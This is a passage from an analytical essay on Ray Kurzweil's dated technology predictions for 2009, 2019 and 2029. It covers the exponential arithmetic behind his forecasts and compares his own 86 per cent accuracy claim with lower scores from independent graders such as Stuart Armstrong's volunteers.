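# Singularitarian futurists' dated predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029

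## What was predicted, and how were the dates worked out?

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes further change too fast or too strange to foresee. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term in a 1993 essay. Singularitarians are writers who expect that point within decades and treat it as something to plan for or bring about. There were few of them in the 1990s and 2000s. Besides Vinge, those who published dates include Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; Hugo de Garis, who worked on building artificial brains at a laboratory in Kyoto; Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of AI; and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor.

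Kurzweil had an unusually wide audience. Over 800 people came to a Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009 (Orban and Fox, 2009), and the reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) credited Kurzweil's popular books with much of the interest in this kind of futurism.

Four of those books matter for the dates. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) included forecasts for the decade ahead, such as that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has the most dated predictions and gives the arithmetic behind some of them. He took the argument further in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to the publisher's note in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he first predicted in the 1999 and 2005 books that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029.

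### Chapters written from the future

In the first two parts of the 1999 book, Kurzweil argues that machines will overtake people. The third part has chapters titled 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, which he wrote in the present tense, as if reporting from each year. He divided the chapters for 2009, 2019 and 2029 into sections with headings such as "The Computer Itself", "Education", "Business and Economics" and "Warfare", and each section is a series of unqualified statements.

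For 2009, Kurzweil wrote that "a $1,000 personal computer can perform about a trillion calculations per second". He also wrote that translating telephones "are commonly used" and that most "routine business transactions take place between a human and a virtual personality".

For 2019 he predicted a $4,000 device with the computing capacity of a human brain. "Keyboards are rare, although they still exist", because people mostly speak and gesture to computers and see their output through glasses or contact lenses. Household robots are "ubiquitous and reliable", life expectancy has passed one hundred, and people are "beginning to have relationships with automated personalities".

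Kurzweil predicted that by 2029, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a thousand human brains. Displays would be implanted in the eyes, and there would be "almost no human employment in production, agriculture, and transportation". Computers would routinely pass what look like valid forms of the Turing test, though controversy about machine intelligence would persist. In this test, judges converse by text with a machine and with people and try to tell which is the machine. Machines would also claim to be conscious, and most people would believe them.

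None of these statements has a probability attached. They rely on words like "most", "commonly", "routinely" and "rare", which leave readers to decide how much is enough. He did allow that he "may be off by a year or two" on the hardware dates.

Each of these chapters closes with a conversation between Kurzweil and Molly, an invented reader who ages as the book moves forward in time. These conversations also make the predictions harder to count, because it is hard to tell whether their details are forecasts or only part of the story. In 2009, Molly uses a translating telephone but complains that it keeps getting things wrong. In 2019, she looks back on 2013, when a former student in Oklahoma released an engineered flu virus that killed sixteen thousand people.

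### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil developed his method as an inventor. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) explained that most inventions fail because of bad timing, so around 1980 he began charting measures of technology so that he could design products for the world that would exist when he finished them. He came to believe that information technologies become exponentially more powerful and cheaper, and that this continues across successive kinds of hardware. He named this the law of accelerating returns.

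The evidence for it in the 1999 book is mainly a chart of forty-nine calculating machines, from a mechanical one that Kurzweil dated to 1900 to a Pentium II personal computer of 1998. For each machine he plotted the price-performance, which is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The points fall close to a straight line. Because the vertical scale goes up in powers of ten, a straight line means exponential growth, in which the quantity doubles at a fixed interval. If the doubling time is *d* years, the same money buys 2^(*t*/*d*) times as much after *t* years.

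By Kurzweil's figures, growth in computing power also sped up. He put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the late 1990s. Growth whose rate is itself growing is called "double exponential", and in 2010 Kurzweil described the whole record as "perfectly smooth, doubly exponential growth". In 1999 he had been more careful and had given a fairly mundane explanation for the acceleration. Shrinking a transistor makes it switch faster and also lets a manufacturer fit more transistors on a chip. Early computers gained mainly from the extra speed. During the 1990s chips began to perform several calculations at once, so the extra transistors also began to raise performance. If speed and transistor count each double every two years, the combined gain is fourfold, which is the same as one doubling a year.

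On that explanation, the speeding-up is a one-off, and Kurzweil did not project it forward. His dates assume a steady doubling every twelve months. The double exponential gets a lot of attention, but it has little effect on the forecasts for 2019 and 2029 beyond justifying a start from the fastest rate on the chart. Kurzweil also wrote that a given sum bought about a hundred million times more computing than it had half a century earlier. That is between 26 and 27 doublings, or one every 1.9 years on average.

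The remaining claim is that when one kind of computing hardware reaches its limits, another takes over. Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of components on a chip doubles roughly every two years, to end by 2020, when parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms thick. But he counted chips as the fifth kind of computing hardware, after mechanical devices, electrical relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each kind follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Kurzweil said in 2010 that the levelling off creates pressure to find a successor, whose rapid improvement then continues the longer exponential trend. His candidates in 1999 included chips stacked in three dimensions, carbon nanotubes, light and DNA. He left quantum computers out of the projections.

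Five kinds of hardware are a short series from which to conclude that a successor will always arrive in time. Kurzweil knew the standard objection that exponential trends usually reach a limit, as when rabbits in Australia multiply until they meet a predator or run out of food. He replied that technology is an evolutionary process that builds on its own results. Engineers use this year's computers to design next year's, so each advance shortens the wait for the next. He tied this to a more general principle, that the time between important events in a process shrinks as order increases, where "order" means information that fits a purpose. He argued that evolution and technology both speed up because both accumulate order.

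The feedback from tools to better tools is real. The general principle is much weaker support, because order in this sense has no unit of measurement and nobody can derive a doubling time from it. The twelve-month doubling time comes entirely from the chart and from what chipmakers were achieving at the time. Kurzweil mentioned a rival view from Randy Isaac of IBM, that Moore's law is a set of industry expectations and goals. If Isaac was right, the trend lasts as long as companies can afford to keep meeting the goals, and it gives no assurance that whatever comes after chips will improve at the same rate.

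Kurzweil's statement of the law changed somewhat over time. In the 1999 version, computation grows "essentially without limit". By 2010 he accepted that physics sets limits, which he expected computing to reach late in this century, and he restricted the law to information technologies. It did not cover razors, for example, and he did not think anyone should expect eight blades just because the number had gone from one to two to four.

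### From a brain to a year

A price trend gives a date only if there is a target for it to reach. For the machine equivalent of a brain, Kurzweil multiplied three numbers:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

That is 20 million billion calculations per second, an estimate of brain-equivalent computation, meaning the computing speed that would match a human brain. The estimate treats every connection between neurons as a small calculator, all running at once, and assumes that nothing else inside the neuron needs simulating. Kurzweil thought it was on the high side, since other estimates were ten to a thousand times lower. The 200 is an average, and one source in his endnotes put the peak firing rate of neurons at 250 to 2,000 times a second.

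Kurzweil took his starting price from 1997, when, by his account, $2,000 worth of specialised chips for neural networks (programs loosely modelled on brain cells) could perform about 2 billion connection calculations per second. The figure for the brain is ten million times larger. Doubling 23 times multiplies a number by about 8.4 million, which is close enough, and at one doubling a year that takes until 2020.

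The other hardware dates follow from the same calculation. In 2019, with one doubling fewer, the same computing power costs twice as much, which gives the $4,000 device. (The book's table of contents has $1,000 for that year, and the main text rounds to $1,000 "by around the year 2020"; strictly, the calculation gives 2021 for that price.) Ten more doublings multiply the result by 1,024, which gives the thousand brains in 2029. The trillion calculations per second for 2009 is a weighted average. Kurzweil projected about 100 billion for an ordinary personal computer and 4 trillion for neural chips, and assumed that a quarter of the work would be neural.

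Kurzweil's date for a brain-equivalent machine depended on the hardware he started from. Neural chips gave 2020, and an ordinary personal computer of 1998 gave 2025. He preferred 2020 because he expected most computing to be of the neural kind by then. He also calculated that memory would match the brain's in 2023, assuming prices halved every eighteen months, and that a supercomputer would reach the brain's speed around 2010.

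The doubling time matters far more than any of these choices. The general formula is

year = 1997 + *d* × log₂(target ÷ 2 billion)

where the target is in calculations per second and the logarithm counts the doublings needed. With the starting price and the brain figure left as they are, changing *d* alone gives these dates:

| Doubling time | One brain's capacity for $2,000 | A thousand brains' capacity for $2,000 |
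|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2009 | 2014 |
| 12 months (the 1999 assumption) | 2020 | 2030 |
| 18 months | 2032 | 2047 |
| 24 months | 2044 | 2063 |

Halving the doubling time brings the brain-equivalent machine forward by about twelve years, and doubling it delays the machine by about twenty-three. With a doubling time of 1.9 years, the average over the half-century before the book, the date is 2041.

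Errors in the estimate of the brain's computation move the date less. If the brain needs only a thousandth of the computation that Kurzweil assumed, that removes ten doublings, and at his rate the date moves from 2020 to 2010. If it needs a thousand times more, the date is 2030. He could therefore be fairly relaxed about his figure, although other people's estimates were up to a thousand times lower. If prices also fall more slowly than he supposed, with a doubling time of two years, a thousandfold underestimate adds twenty years instead of ten.

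### What the price trend leaves open

This arithmetic yields calculations per dollar. Even the related prediction that machines would hold more than a tenth of the world's combined human and machine computing power by 2019 also required a guess at how many computers people would own. Kurzweil assumed a billion, up from 100 million in 1998.

Software is a bigger addition. Kurzweil wrote that reaching the brain's capacity "will not automatically result in computers matching the flexibility of human intelligence". He expected researchers to achieve that flexibility by scanning brains and copying their circuitry, and by training neural networks with methods borrowed from evolution. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a March 1999 review of the book, included among his forecasts the ability to scan an entire brain by 2020 to 2025. That forecast depends on instruments and neuroscience,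 and only indirectly on the price of computation.

The connection is loose even by Kurzweil's own account. He claimed that the idle computers on the Internet already had more combined capacity than a human brain. His figures roughly support this, since 100 million computers at 150 million calculations per second each make 1.5 × 10^16 calculations per second. So by his accounting, the hardware for one human-level machine already existed across the network in 1999, but nobody knew how to make it think. The years between brain-equivalent hardware around 2020 and convincing human-level machines in 2029 are an allowance for solving that problem. The endnotes to the 2029 chapter show how he calculated the hardware requirement but not how he chose the length of the allowance.

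Predictions about products and habits depend on even more conditions. For keyboards to become rare by 2019, computing had to get cheap enough to process speech. Programmers then had to make speech recognition work in ordinary rooms, companies had to build machines around it, and people had to prefer talking to typing, even in offices full of colleagues. Only the price of computing can be read from the chart. If each of these four conditions independently had an 80 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 41 per cent. The prediction that nearly all roads would have automated driving systems by 2019 also depended on governments approving and paying for the work. In 2010 Kurzweil listed "which project, company or technical standard will prevail" as unpredictable, and many of the everyday predictions depend on that.

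Kurzweil based his interface predictions on prototypes. His prediction of displays in glasses and contact lenses drew on a device from Microvision, a Seattle company, that projected images onto the retina. He noted that it was expensive and that its buyers were mostly military. His prediction that cables would disappear drew on Bluetooth, a short-range radio link due to go on sale in late 1999 at about $20 a unit. A prototype is decent evidence that a product is possible, but not of how many people will be wearing it in twenty years, and the endnotes have no adoption curves. The 2019 chapter has three endnotes, one on Microvision and two on hardware arithmetic. In the conversation that closes the 2029 chapter, Kurzweil tells Molly that this part of the book was more fun to write because it had fewer references to look up.

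## How did Kurzweil grade his own predictions for 2009?

Kurzweil graded his chapter on 2009 himself, in a review that fills more than a hundred pages of his October 2010 essay. He copied out each prediction, gave it a verdict and set out his evidence, mostly products, sales figures and press reports. Of the 147 predictions he counted, he judged 115 entirely correct by the end of 2009, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He gave his score as 86 per cent, counting the first two groups (127 predictions) and taking no credit for the partially correct ones. Without the "essentially correct" predictions, the score would be 78 per cent.

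### From 108 predictions to 147

This was his second tally. In January 2010 Michael Anissimov, who wrote the blog Accelerating Future, listed seven predictions for 2009 that he thought had failed. Kurzweil replied that the book had made 108 predictions, that 102 of them were correct or essentially correct, and that it was wrong to single out seven. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, published the breakdown in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), a critical article on Kurzweil's record.

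| Kurzweil's verdict | Reply to Anissimov | October 2010 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 | 115 |
| Essentially correct | 13 | 12 |
| Partially correct | 3 | 17 |
| About ten years off | 2 | (no such group) |
| Wrong | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 108 | 147 |
| Correct or essentially correct | 94.4% | 86.4% |

Kurzweil gave the new total without mentioning the old one, so we can only infer why it changed. The three outright failures are probably the same in both tallies. In the reply he described two as about ten years off and one as tongue in cheek, which fits the three he marked wrong in the essay. The score fell because the number of predictions he marked partially correct rose from 3 to 17. Perhaps he became stricter once he had to write out the evidence for each verdict.

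Some of the extra predictions may come from splitting sentences. In the book, a sentence about translating telephones adds that the computer doing the translating "also serves as her phone", and in the essay Kurzweil counted that clause as a separate prediction. Seven of the 147 entries begin mid-sentence like this, and he marked all seven correct. Elsewhere he treated a whole passage as one prediction. A single entry on intelligent assistants, which he marked partially correct, covers speech recognition, a poll about which personalities users prefer, and two invented characters. Because prose has no natural unit for counting predictions, any percentage depends partly on how the grader divides the text.

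The entries also differ a lot in difficulty. Several predict that something will not have happened yet: computers still fail the Turing test, people have not fully accepted household robots, and virtual reality has no satisfactory sense of touch. Kurzweil was right about all of these, and each counts as much towards the 86 per cent as a prediction that China would become a powerful economic player.

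### What he accepted as correct

Kurzweil explained most of his rules while answering critics. One was to read a prediction as claiming no more than its words strictly required. He held that "common" does not mean universal, and that a few examples were enough if he had written nothing about quantity. He marked displays built into eyeglasses correct because companies such as Microvision and NEC made them, and noted that he had never said they would be common. He also marked lifetime patient records in computer databases correct, citing a survey in which 38.4 per cent of American physicians used full or partial electronic records in their offices.

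On this reading, "common" can mean very little. Kurzweil marked as correct his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" in 2009, because makers of image sensors and some other components already stacked their circuits. He also cited analysts who expected chips made with a newer stacking method to reach 6 per cent of the semiconductor market by 2015. Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum, called three-dimensional chips a niche product and said it was simply wrong to insist that they were already widespread.

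Kurzweil was much more relaxed about the names of things. He counted any computer that serves one person as a "personal computer", including a phone or a music player, and objected to reading a text from the 1990s through later marketing categories. He had a point, since a smartphone does much of what he had described under the older name. But Rennie noted in IEEE Spectrum that many of Kurzweil's defences depend on the exact wording, and found this hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's complaint to Anissimov about "myopic" readings of his words.

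Kurzweil also argued that he had made his predictions "by decades (not years)", so he counted a prediction as "essentially correct" if it had failed by the end of 2009 but looked likely to come true within a year or two. He gave this grade to his prediction that supercomputers would match the brain's 20 million billion calculations per second, because IBM was building such a machine for 2012. In the same essay, he allowed more time for a page of predictions for 2010 from *The Singularity Is Near*, saying that if one of them came true in 2013, it would still be essentially correct.

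He sometimes gave the top grade to predictions that came true late. The book predicted that telephone calls would "routinely" include high-resolution moving images. Kurzweil marked this correct, while acknowledging that most American wireless carriers did not yet offer video calls. His evidence included Skype on personal computers, which had hundreds of millions of users, and Apple's FaceTime, which came out in June 2010. By his own definitions, "essentially correct" would have fit mobile phones better.

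Kurzweil illustrated the rule about near misses with his film *The Singularity Is Near: A True Story About the Future*, in which an artificial character named Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Her failure in 2029 means that, in the film, Kurzweil loses a bet he had made in real life with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil accepted that Kapor would be entitled to the money, but asked whose vision of the future would have been right. He took Kapor to be implying that a machine able to pass the test was centuries away, if it was possible at all, rather than four years late.

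### Five of the verdicts

Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry such as wristwatches, rings, earrings", and he marked this correct. He wrote that people carried phones in their shirt pockets and on their belts, and wore small iPods on their sleeves while running. He also mentioned hearing aids, health monitors woven into underwear, a running shoe with a microprocessor in the sole, and a jacket with eighteen pockets for gadgets. The hearing aids and the shoe are real examples, and he cited a market researcher's figure of about 500 million processors sold for wearable uses in 2009. But carrying a phone in a jacket pocket does not embed it in the jacket, and he offered no evidence that computers in rings or earrings were common.

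Kurzweil gave the verdict "essentially correct" to his prediction that people "typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", linked by a body network. He imagined someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, an iPod, a wireless headset, a desktop computer and a printer. He thought this came close to a dozen because many devices contain more than one computer, and that chips with two, four or eight cores would soon take the total past twelve. His count therefore treats each core as a separate computer and a printer as "around" the body. Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum, asked how many of these devices formed a network, beyond a phone and its earpiece.

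Kurzweil graded "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct because music players, cameras, phones, tablets and game players far outnumbered laptops. He said the full passage showed that he meant devices that make phone calls, access the Web and give directions, but few music players or cameras in 2009 did those things. A few pages earlier, he had used "portable computers" to mean laptops. To show that people "primarily use portable computers", he cited worldwide sales for the third quarter of 2008, when laptops, all of which had keyboards, narrowly outsold desktops, 38.6 million to 38.5 million. Each verdict is arguable on its own, but the two rely on different meanings of "portable computer".

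Kurzweil gave different grades to two nearly identical predictions about speech translation. The first was that translating telephone technology would be "commonly used for many language pairs". The second, in the book's section on disabilities, was that listening machines would translate speech in real time and that hearing people would commonly use them too. By his own account, no translating telephone was on sale as of June 2009. That October, an iPhone app called Jibbigo began translating speech between Spanish and English, and it became the top iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch there. Kurzweil cited the app for both predictions. He marked the first essentially correct, conceding that one could argue about how common the technology was, and marked the second correct.

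He also marked "Warfare is dominated by unmanned intelligent airborne devices" correct. The American military had 167 drones in 2001 and about 5,500 by 2009, and its Predators and Reapers were flying 34 surveillance patrols a day over Iraq and Afghanistan, up from 12 in 2006. These figures are strong evidence of growth, but they don't show that drones dominated warfare in general. Kurzweil himself wrote that unmanned systems would "soon" outnumber manned aircraft, so they did not yet. In the essay's overview he called the prediction "certainly true in Afghanistan" and in the American campaign in Pakistan, a narrower claim than the book's. He also judged essentially correct a companion prediction that many of these flying weapons would be the size of small birds or smaller, though the main deployed example was the Raven, an observation drone with a wingspan of four and a half feet.

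Many of the other verdicts are hard to dispute. Telephones had become mainly wireless. By one estimate, 67 per cent of the world's people used mobile phones in 2009 and under 18 per cent used fixed lines. Many students took courses online. Blind people could buy a palm-sized machine that read print aloud, which Kurzweil's own company had launched in 2008. He cited products from his present and former companies throughout the essay, especially for reading and speech. A forecaster can fairly build what he forecast, but a product launch shows only that the product exists, and many of the predictions were about what most people would be doing.

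### The three he marked wrong

One of the three was that most text would be created by speaking. Kurzweil wrote that this would probably not be true in several years either, though it might be within ten. Here too he graded almost the same claim twice. He marked the prediction that people would create the majority of text with dictation software as partially correct in the section on computers, but marked "most textual language is created by speaking" as wrong in the section on education.

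Another prediction was that cars would steer themselves on long journeys by locking on to sensors in intelligent roads. Kurzweil described this prediction as about ten years off and pointed to Google's experimental cars, which had covered more than 140,000 miles. The last prediction was that a company "west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon Line" would be worth more than a trillion dollars. He had meant Microsoft, partly as a joke, which was worth a quarter of that. PetroChina had briefly passed a trillion dollars in 2007, and Kurzweil noted with a smiley that Beijing is also west of the Mississippi. He still marked the prediction wrong because he had not been thinking of foreign companies.

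Eight of the 20 predictions that Kurzweil marked partially correct or wrong involve computers that take dictation, hold a conversation or talk in a human voice. He knew this field well, having developed commercial speech recognition systems himself.

### His answer to the critics

Kurzweil accused some of his critics of selection bias. He said one commentator had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, leaving out nearly all of the 127 that Kurzweil counted as successes. His point about method is right, because seven misses picked from a chapter cannot give a success rate. Going through every prediction in public was the proper response, and it let readers check his verdicts, which nobody could do with the tally of 108.

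Kurzweil's second argument for the "essentially correct" group was that critics had said such predictions were off by decades or centuries, or would never come true. If so, being two years late would be a small error compared with theirs. This is a sensible way to decide between rival forecasts, but he named nobody who had made such criticisms of the predictions for 2009, and many of those predictions were not bold enough to attract that kind of doubt. Rennie made a similar point in IEEE Spectrum about Kurzweil's 1990 forecast of a networked society. In 1987, French households were already using almost three million terminals of the state-sponsored Minitel service to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

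Kurzweil took up forecasting to time his inventions, though, and a few years matter a great deal for that purpose. Rennie remarked that anyone who had started a business expecting widespread real-time speech translation on Kurzweil's schedule could be in trouble.

### How the 86 per cent spread

Other people later repeated the figure without the verdicts it was based on. Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed the track records of well-known futurists, quoted a version from Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. Diamandis wrote that of the 147 predictions Kurzweil had made "since the 1990's", 115 were correct and another 12 essentially correct, "a stunning 86% accuracy rate". Luu thought several other writers had probably picked up the claim from Diamandis.

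Diamandis gave the same numbers as Kurzweil but wrongly presented the 147 predictions as everything Kurzweil had predicted since the 1990s. They all come from one book and concern one year, 2009. The same book has many more predictions for 2019, 2029 and 2099, which nobody could have graded in 2010. In the passage that Luu quoted, Diamandis also left out that Kurzweil had graded the predictions himself.

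## What did independent graders find for 2009?

Independent graders gave Kurzweil much lower marks than he gave himself. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), by the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong, was the most thorough grading. Nine volunteers judged statements from the 2009 chapter, and 42 per cent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". A second group of volunteers gave those verdicts 30 per cent of the time, and Luu later put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent. Journalists had also reviewed the predictions, mostly by arguing from examples.

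### Two journalists' objections

Besides disputing particular verdicts, Rennie argued in IEEE Spectrum that Kurzweil's clearest successes were seldom original, and that most of his other predictions had so many loopholes that hardly anything could prove them wrong. His opening example was from a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to embed in clothes and surroundings. Read literally, that was false. Rennie wrote that if Kurzweil only meant that phones and other small devices would take over much of a computer's work, it had already happened by 2005. The BlackBerry smartphone had been on sale since 2002, and many people in the audience may have had something like it in their pockets.

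Rennie found another loophole in the 1999 book's predictions about cancer. In the formal discussion, Kurzweil suggested only that drugs to stop tumours from growing blood vessels would help reduce the disease. In one of the book's invented conversations, a character from the future tells him this was an understatement, because new treatments have ended most forms of cancer as a major killer. Kurzweil replies that he wasn't willing to predict that. The cures didn't arrive, and he can point to that disclaimer, but he could also have cited the conversation as a correct prediction if they had.

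Alex Knapp reviewed the predictions for 2009 in Forbes in March 2012 and found most of them wrong. A writer for The New Atlantis named his comment on the economy as a favourite. Kurzweil had written that advances in computing would bring continued economic expansion, and that falling prices would spread from computers to the rest of the economy. Knapp answered that the technology bubble burst soon after the book came out and that a decade of stagnation followed. He added that better computing had arguably made possible the financial instruments behind the later crash, and called the prediction "Wrong in every way". This verdict is a bit too sweeping, because Kurzweil also claimed in the same passage that computing deeply affects nearly every part of the economy, and Knapp's point about finance rather supports that claim.

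Knapp posted Kurzweil's rebuttal on his blog. The writer for The New Atlantis thought Kurzweil made a few good points, but noticed that he had cited a detailed report on the accuracy of his predictions without mentioning that he wrote it.

### Ten paragraphs chosen at random

Kurzweil had complained that his critics picked out his failures. Armstrong's first grading, in 2012, avoided this by randomly selecting ten of the 63 paragraphs of predictions in the 2009 chapter. He graded each as true, weakly true, weakly false or false. He gave the predictions until the end of 2011 to come true, because many seemed to have been squeezed into a "ten years from 1999" format. Otherwise he gave no credit for near misses, and he ignored how easy or original a prediction was.

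Armstrong judged five of the ten predictions true to some extent: those about the central place of computers in education, palm-sized reading machines for blind people, the decline of cables, spoken assistants, and powered devices that help paraplegics walk. The extra two years mattered for the last two. His evidence for spoken assistants was mainly Apple's Siri, released in 2011, and he noted that the walking devices had missed the 2009 date.

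The grader found four paragraphs false to some extent: those on dictation, students' voice-operated tablets, intelligent roads and virtual-experience software. He couldn't classify the tenth paragraph, which predicted an underclass of stable size, because the underclass was growing by some measures and shrinking by others.

He then worked out what ten results could tell him about the whole chapter. Suppose that every prediction has the same chance *p* of being true and that, before any grading, all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally likely. If the unclassifiable paragraph is as likely to be true as false, the probability of each value of *p* after the grading is proportional to

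*p*⁵(1 − *p*)⁵ + *p*⁶(1 − *p*)⁴ = *p*⁵(1 − *p*)⁴

The mean of this distribution is 6/11, or about 55 per cent. Kurzweil's own figure of 86 per cent falls at the 99th percentile, so on these assumptions there is about a 1 per cent chance that his true rate was that high. When Armstrong changed the two most doubtful verdicts in Kurzweil's favour, 86 per cent still fell at the 94th percentile.

The distribution is wide, though, with 95 per cent of it between 26 and 81 per cent. Ten paragraphs were enough to make Kurzweil's score look implausible, but too few to give a useful estimate of the correct one. The formula also treats all of Armstrong's verdicts as correct, and he was only one grader.

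### Nine volunteers and 172 statements

In *Checking Kurzweil's track record* (2012), Armstrong asked for help grading the predictions. He had split them into 172 short statements so that paragraphs that were only partly right could be graded in pieces. He recruited on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, and on a Reddit forum for futurology. Eighteen people volunteered and nine did the work, according to his companion post on method, *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*.

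Each volunteer received the numbers 1 to 172 in a different random order and worked down the list, so anyone who stopped early would still have graded a random sample. The volunteers made 531 assessments, about three for each statement. The least active grader did ten, and Olivia Schaefer did all 172.

Armstrong's instructions were stricter than Kurzweil's rules in most respects. He told the volunteer graders that a prediction "is something that allows you to make a profit", meaning that someone who believed it in 1999 could have used it to do better than someone who didn't. Graders had to decide what words like "many" and "routinely" would have meant to a reader at the time, and were told not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt.

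Two of the instructions helped Kurzweil. The deadline was again 2011, and graders were not to penalise triviality, so "Computers will get faster" would have counted as true. Graders also had to judge each statement separately. One volunteer marked "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" false, and then had to mark the next statement, that local roads were still mostly conventional, true. The second statement only qualifies the first, but both counted equally in Kurzweil's score.

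The volunteers used a five-point scale, with these results:

| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27.5% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15.4% |
| Cannot decide | 58 | 10.9% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 13.7% |
| False | 172 | 32.4% |

Armstrong reported that 42 per cent of the verdicts were true or weakly true and 46 per cent were false or weakly false. The counts give 43 per cent for the first figure; he seems to have added two percentages that were already rounded down. Excluding undecided verdicts, 48 per cent were true or weakly true.

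These results count against Rennie's view that most of the predictions were close to unfalsifiable. The volunteers usually thought they could tell whether a statement had come true. They chose "cannot decide" for only about one assessment in nine, and 60 per cent of their verdicts were at one end of the scale or the other. They called a statement plainly false about a third of the time.

Schaefer made nearly a third of the assessments, so her opinions could have dominated the total. Armstrong gave all nine volunteers equal weight by working out the percentages for each one and averaging them, and the results changed by only about one percentage point. One busy grader therefore doesn't explain the low score, but the volunteers may still have disagreed about individual statements. Armstrong put the anonymised verdicts online, and a reader who took a first look thought there was a fair amount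 of disagreement.

The volunteers also knew whose predictions they were grading. Armstrong argued in *Checking Kurzweil's track record* that blind grading was impractical because few people who knew enough about technology would be unaware of the predictions. Several readers doubted this. One had never heard Kurzweil mentioned among a circle of graduate students and self-described geeks, and another suggested hiring graders through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

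Not all the volunteers were neutral about Kurzweil. One man who offered to grade ten statements warned that he had found *The Singularity Is Near* "utterly, comprehensively wrongheaded". Armstrong later thanked eight of the nine graders by name, and this man is not among them, though he could be the ninth, who stayed anonymous. Recruiting from a futurology forum could just as easily have brought in admirers, so it is hard to say whether any bias favored Kurzweil or counted against him.

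### A harsher second group

Malo Bourgon organised a parallel grading on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points for good works. About five people took part, according to a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*. They rated 30 per cent of the statements true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false, which leaves 13 per cent undecided.

This group worked under looser rules. Its members could choose which statements to grade, and they entered their verdicts in a shared record where others could add a second opinion. They gave 171 first assessments and 33 second opinions. The second opinions mostly agreed with the first, but that is weak evidence of reliability if the second grader could see the first verdict.

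The freedom to choose statements probably did little to lower the score, because the group covered every statement except one that the organisers had left out by accident. The small number of graders seems a more likely cause, since most statements had only one grader. The Youtopia volunteers were also never told to judge each statement separately from its neighbours, so a grader who had just rejected intelligent roads might well have rejected the statement about local roads too. Whatever the reason, two groups with the same book, the same deadline and almost the same instructions reached scores 12 percentage points apart, so any single figure for Kurzweil's accuracy should have a margin of error at least that large.

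### The missing comparison

It is hard to know whether 42 per cent is a good score. Armstrong wrote that even 30 per cent was far better than chance, because there are many more ways for a prediction to be false than true. Readers who asked what the chance rate was were told that the comparison was a subjective impression and that there was no decent way to calculate the rate.

Chance is a poor standard because anybody in 1999 could have beaten randomly generated statements by assuming that most things would stay the same. A better comparison would be with another forecaster, or with an ordinary reader who had marked the same statements true or false at the time. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* had done roughly that as a high-school student, noting in the margins of Kurzweil's book which predictions seemed right, and offered to look for the old copy.

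Another reader proposed comparing Kurzweil with Joseph McMoneagle, a self-described psychic whose 1998 book also made dated predictions about technology. McMoneagle predicted that the average machine in 2008 would have 128 megabytes of memory, which was far too low. A third suggestion was to give some graders the opposite of each prediction, such as "will not be ubiquitous" in place of "will be ubiquitous". If the shares of graders who accepted the two versions added up to more than 100 per cent, that would show how readily people agree with vague statements. None of these ideas became part of the study.

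The number 172 also overstates the size of the test. As one commenter pointed out, a forecaster can predict the continuation of Moore's law once, or make separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software that all depend on it. Those predictions will tend to succeed or fail together, as will the several statements in the 2009 chapter that assume people will talk to their computers.

### Good predictions, poor self-assessment

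Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used the volunteers' results in one of five case studies. They called 42 per cent "impressive" because the predictions were often quite specific, and sometimes failed for that reason. Their example was the prediction that people would combine unused computing capacity on the Internet into virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. They accepted that hindsight makes it very hard to judge how surprising such a prediction was in 1999.

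They were much less impressed by Kurzweil's grading of himself. Both of his tallies differed so much from the volunteers' verdicts that they concluded he "does not make good use of feedback". A forecaster who counts most of his misses as hits has little reason to change his methods. They therefore advised readers to pay more attention to Kurzweil's model of exponential progress than to his personal judgement. They noted that experts in many fields are better at building models than at making predictions themselves.

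Armstrong and colleagues accepted only part of the model, however. They tested the law of accelerating returns by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. It did badly as an account of biological evolution and the whole history of technology. More meteor impacts could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, and the ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution. They decided that the general law was "almost certainly in error" and was best treated as a literary device. The narrower claim about computing did much better, because they could think of few ways for technological civilisation to have survived the previous fifty years without exponential growth in computing.

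They also took the 42 per cent as a validation of the computing model, but the evidence for this is weaker. The figure combines predictions about chips with others about schools, roads, warfare and the economy, and the case study doesn't break it down by subject. The overall score could have been about 42 per cent whether computing kept exactly to Kurzweil's curve while most of his social predictions failed, or fell behind it while the easy predictions came true.

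## Why do the grades run from 7 to 86 per cent?

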